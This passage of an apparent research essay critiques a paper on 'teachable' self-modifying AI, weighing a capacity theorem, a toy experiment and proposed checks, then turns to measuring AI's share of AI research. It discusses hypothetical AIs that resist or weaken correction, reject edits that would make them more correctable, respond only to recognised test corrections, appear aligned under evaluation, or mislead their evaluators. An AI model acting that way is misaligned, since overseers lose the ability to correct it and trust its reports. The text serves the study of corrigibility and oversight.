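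The result supports stopping early, but it does not test the guarantee. With a capacity limit of 31, c = 1 and 60 validation examples, ε_V would be 0.75, and the gate would require an improvement of at least 1.5, even though the error cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues set c to 0.1, which by the same formula makes ε_V about 0.075. But with labels this noisy, the measured error of even one fixed hypothesis on 60 examples can easily be off by 0.12. The capacity gate may also have had no effect. If capacity is the degree plus one, as it is with a single input, a limit of 31 allows every polynomial the program could try.

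### From capacity to correction

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) use the theorem to argue that a safe self-modifying AI must be both well behaved and *teachable*. They call an AI teachable if, after any self-modifications it is allowed to make, it can still take in new information from people and generalize from it. Safety tests usually examine how an AI behaves now, so an AI that can edit its learning procedure may pass them all and still change how it will respond when people correct it later.

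They connect to the theorem because corrections are scarce. Suppose people give an AI 200 examples of when it should have asked permission. If the AI's capacity is far above 200, it can learn each example as an exception and leave its general behaviour unchanged. It would then comply in those 200 situations, but people could not infer from this whether it would comply in a new one.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. Current networks often generalize from a few thousand corrections despite having billions of weights. By the theorem's standard, they had no guarantee of generalizing even before they modified themselves, so excess capacity does not distinguish teachable systems from unteachable ones.

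The theorem is also about growth in capacity, whereas most of the dangers that Wang and colleagues describe involve an AI losing something or becoming harder to correct. An AI might prune concepts such as consent or deception because they do not help it earn reward. It might give less weight to human corrections while continuing to learn from its task, or adopt a policy of rejecting any edit that would make it easier to correct. None of these changes raises capacity. In the extreme case, an AI that deleted every hypothesis but one would have capacity 0. It would meet the theorem's condition, since its error would always equal the best in its class, but no correction could change its hypothesis.

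The theorem also assumes that one unchanging process generates all the examples, but people often need to correct an AI because a law, a task or their own opinion has changed.

Other results support the worry better. The agent with eight bits of memory lost the ability to learn even though its capacity never grew. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has a reason to resist changes to its utility function, and therefore to weaken the means by which people make them. Wang and colleagues cite research on *loss of plasticity*, in which some deep networks become worse at learning from new experience as training continues. A self-modifying AI could speed up that process, or stop whatever procedure its designers use to counteract it.

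Wang and colleagues add what they describe as a toy illustration. They trained one classifier until the total size of its updates reached a fixed limit, and another until the total was more than twice that limit. Their accuracy on familiar data was nearly the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second, though each figure varied by more than 0.03 between runs.

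They then gave both classifiers the same limited set of corrections and measured the improvement on similar cases. The capped classifier's accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points and the other's by 0.44. The difference is 6 cases in 10,000, less than a fifth of the reported variation. Wang and colleagues present it as a drop of about 12 per cent in the effect of correction. After correction, the capped classifier was ahead by about one percentage point, but nearly all of that lead must have existed before the corrections. Both classifiers had the same hypothesis class and neither edited its own learning procedure, so the experiment tests the effect of longer training, not the inference from the capacity theorem to teachability.

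Wang and colleagues' practical proposals do not depend on the theorem. Before accepting a self-modification, developers could apply a fixed set of corrections to a copy of the modified AI and measure how much its behaviour changes in related cases. They could reject any edit that reduces this change below a set minimum, which would catch the AI with one hypothesis. They could also reserve part of the network for learning from corrections, so that ordinary training for reward cannot use it up. Wang and colleagues stress that the AI must not be able to rewrite the check, and suggest placing it in separate software or hardware, or requiring outside approval.

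They admit that keeping an AI correctable may reduce its performance, and compare this to keeping a safe braking distance. A less obvious drawback is that an AI that must respond to corrections will also respond to mistaken or malicious ones, the same problem that Demski's trainers face in deciding how much money to give their traders. A capable AI might also recognise the standard corrections as a test and respond only to those. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that existing language models can appear aligned during evaluation while pursuing something else, so developers would need to vary the corrections and keep them secret.

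### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Developers now use AI systems to do part of the research that produces the next ones. To measure that share, a developer has to decide whether a person or an AI led each piece of work. Suppose a developer uses its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work rated as AI-led rises from 1 per cent in February to 30 per cent in August.

The August figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters are wrong. If they wrongly credit the AI with a tenth of the work that people led, and miss a tenth of the work that the AI led, its true share in August was 25 per cent. But with those error rates, they would have reported at least 10 per cent in February. If they were equally reliable in both months, they wrongly credited the AI with at most about 1 per cent of people's work, and its true share in August was at least 29 per cent. Their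 reliability may have differed between the two months, because work in which a person and a model trade ideas all day is harder to classify than work that a person does with occasional help.

Jaiswal describes a related problem that arises whenever one AI does research and another judges it. The researcher may know more than the evaluator about what it did and found, so it may be able to mislead the evaluator instead of improving the result. The developer in the example could check its ratings by having people classify a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' answers.

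Even an accurate figure for the AI's share of the research would not measure how much its work improves the next model. A quarter of the research could produce most of the progress or almost none of it. A developer could measure the effect by training pairs of small models that are identical except for the AI-led changes, then comparing them on tests the AI could not have seen. The developer would still have to assume that the small models' results hold at full scale, which is another induction about a learning procedure.
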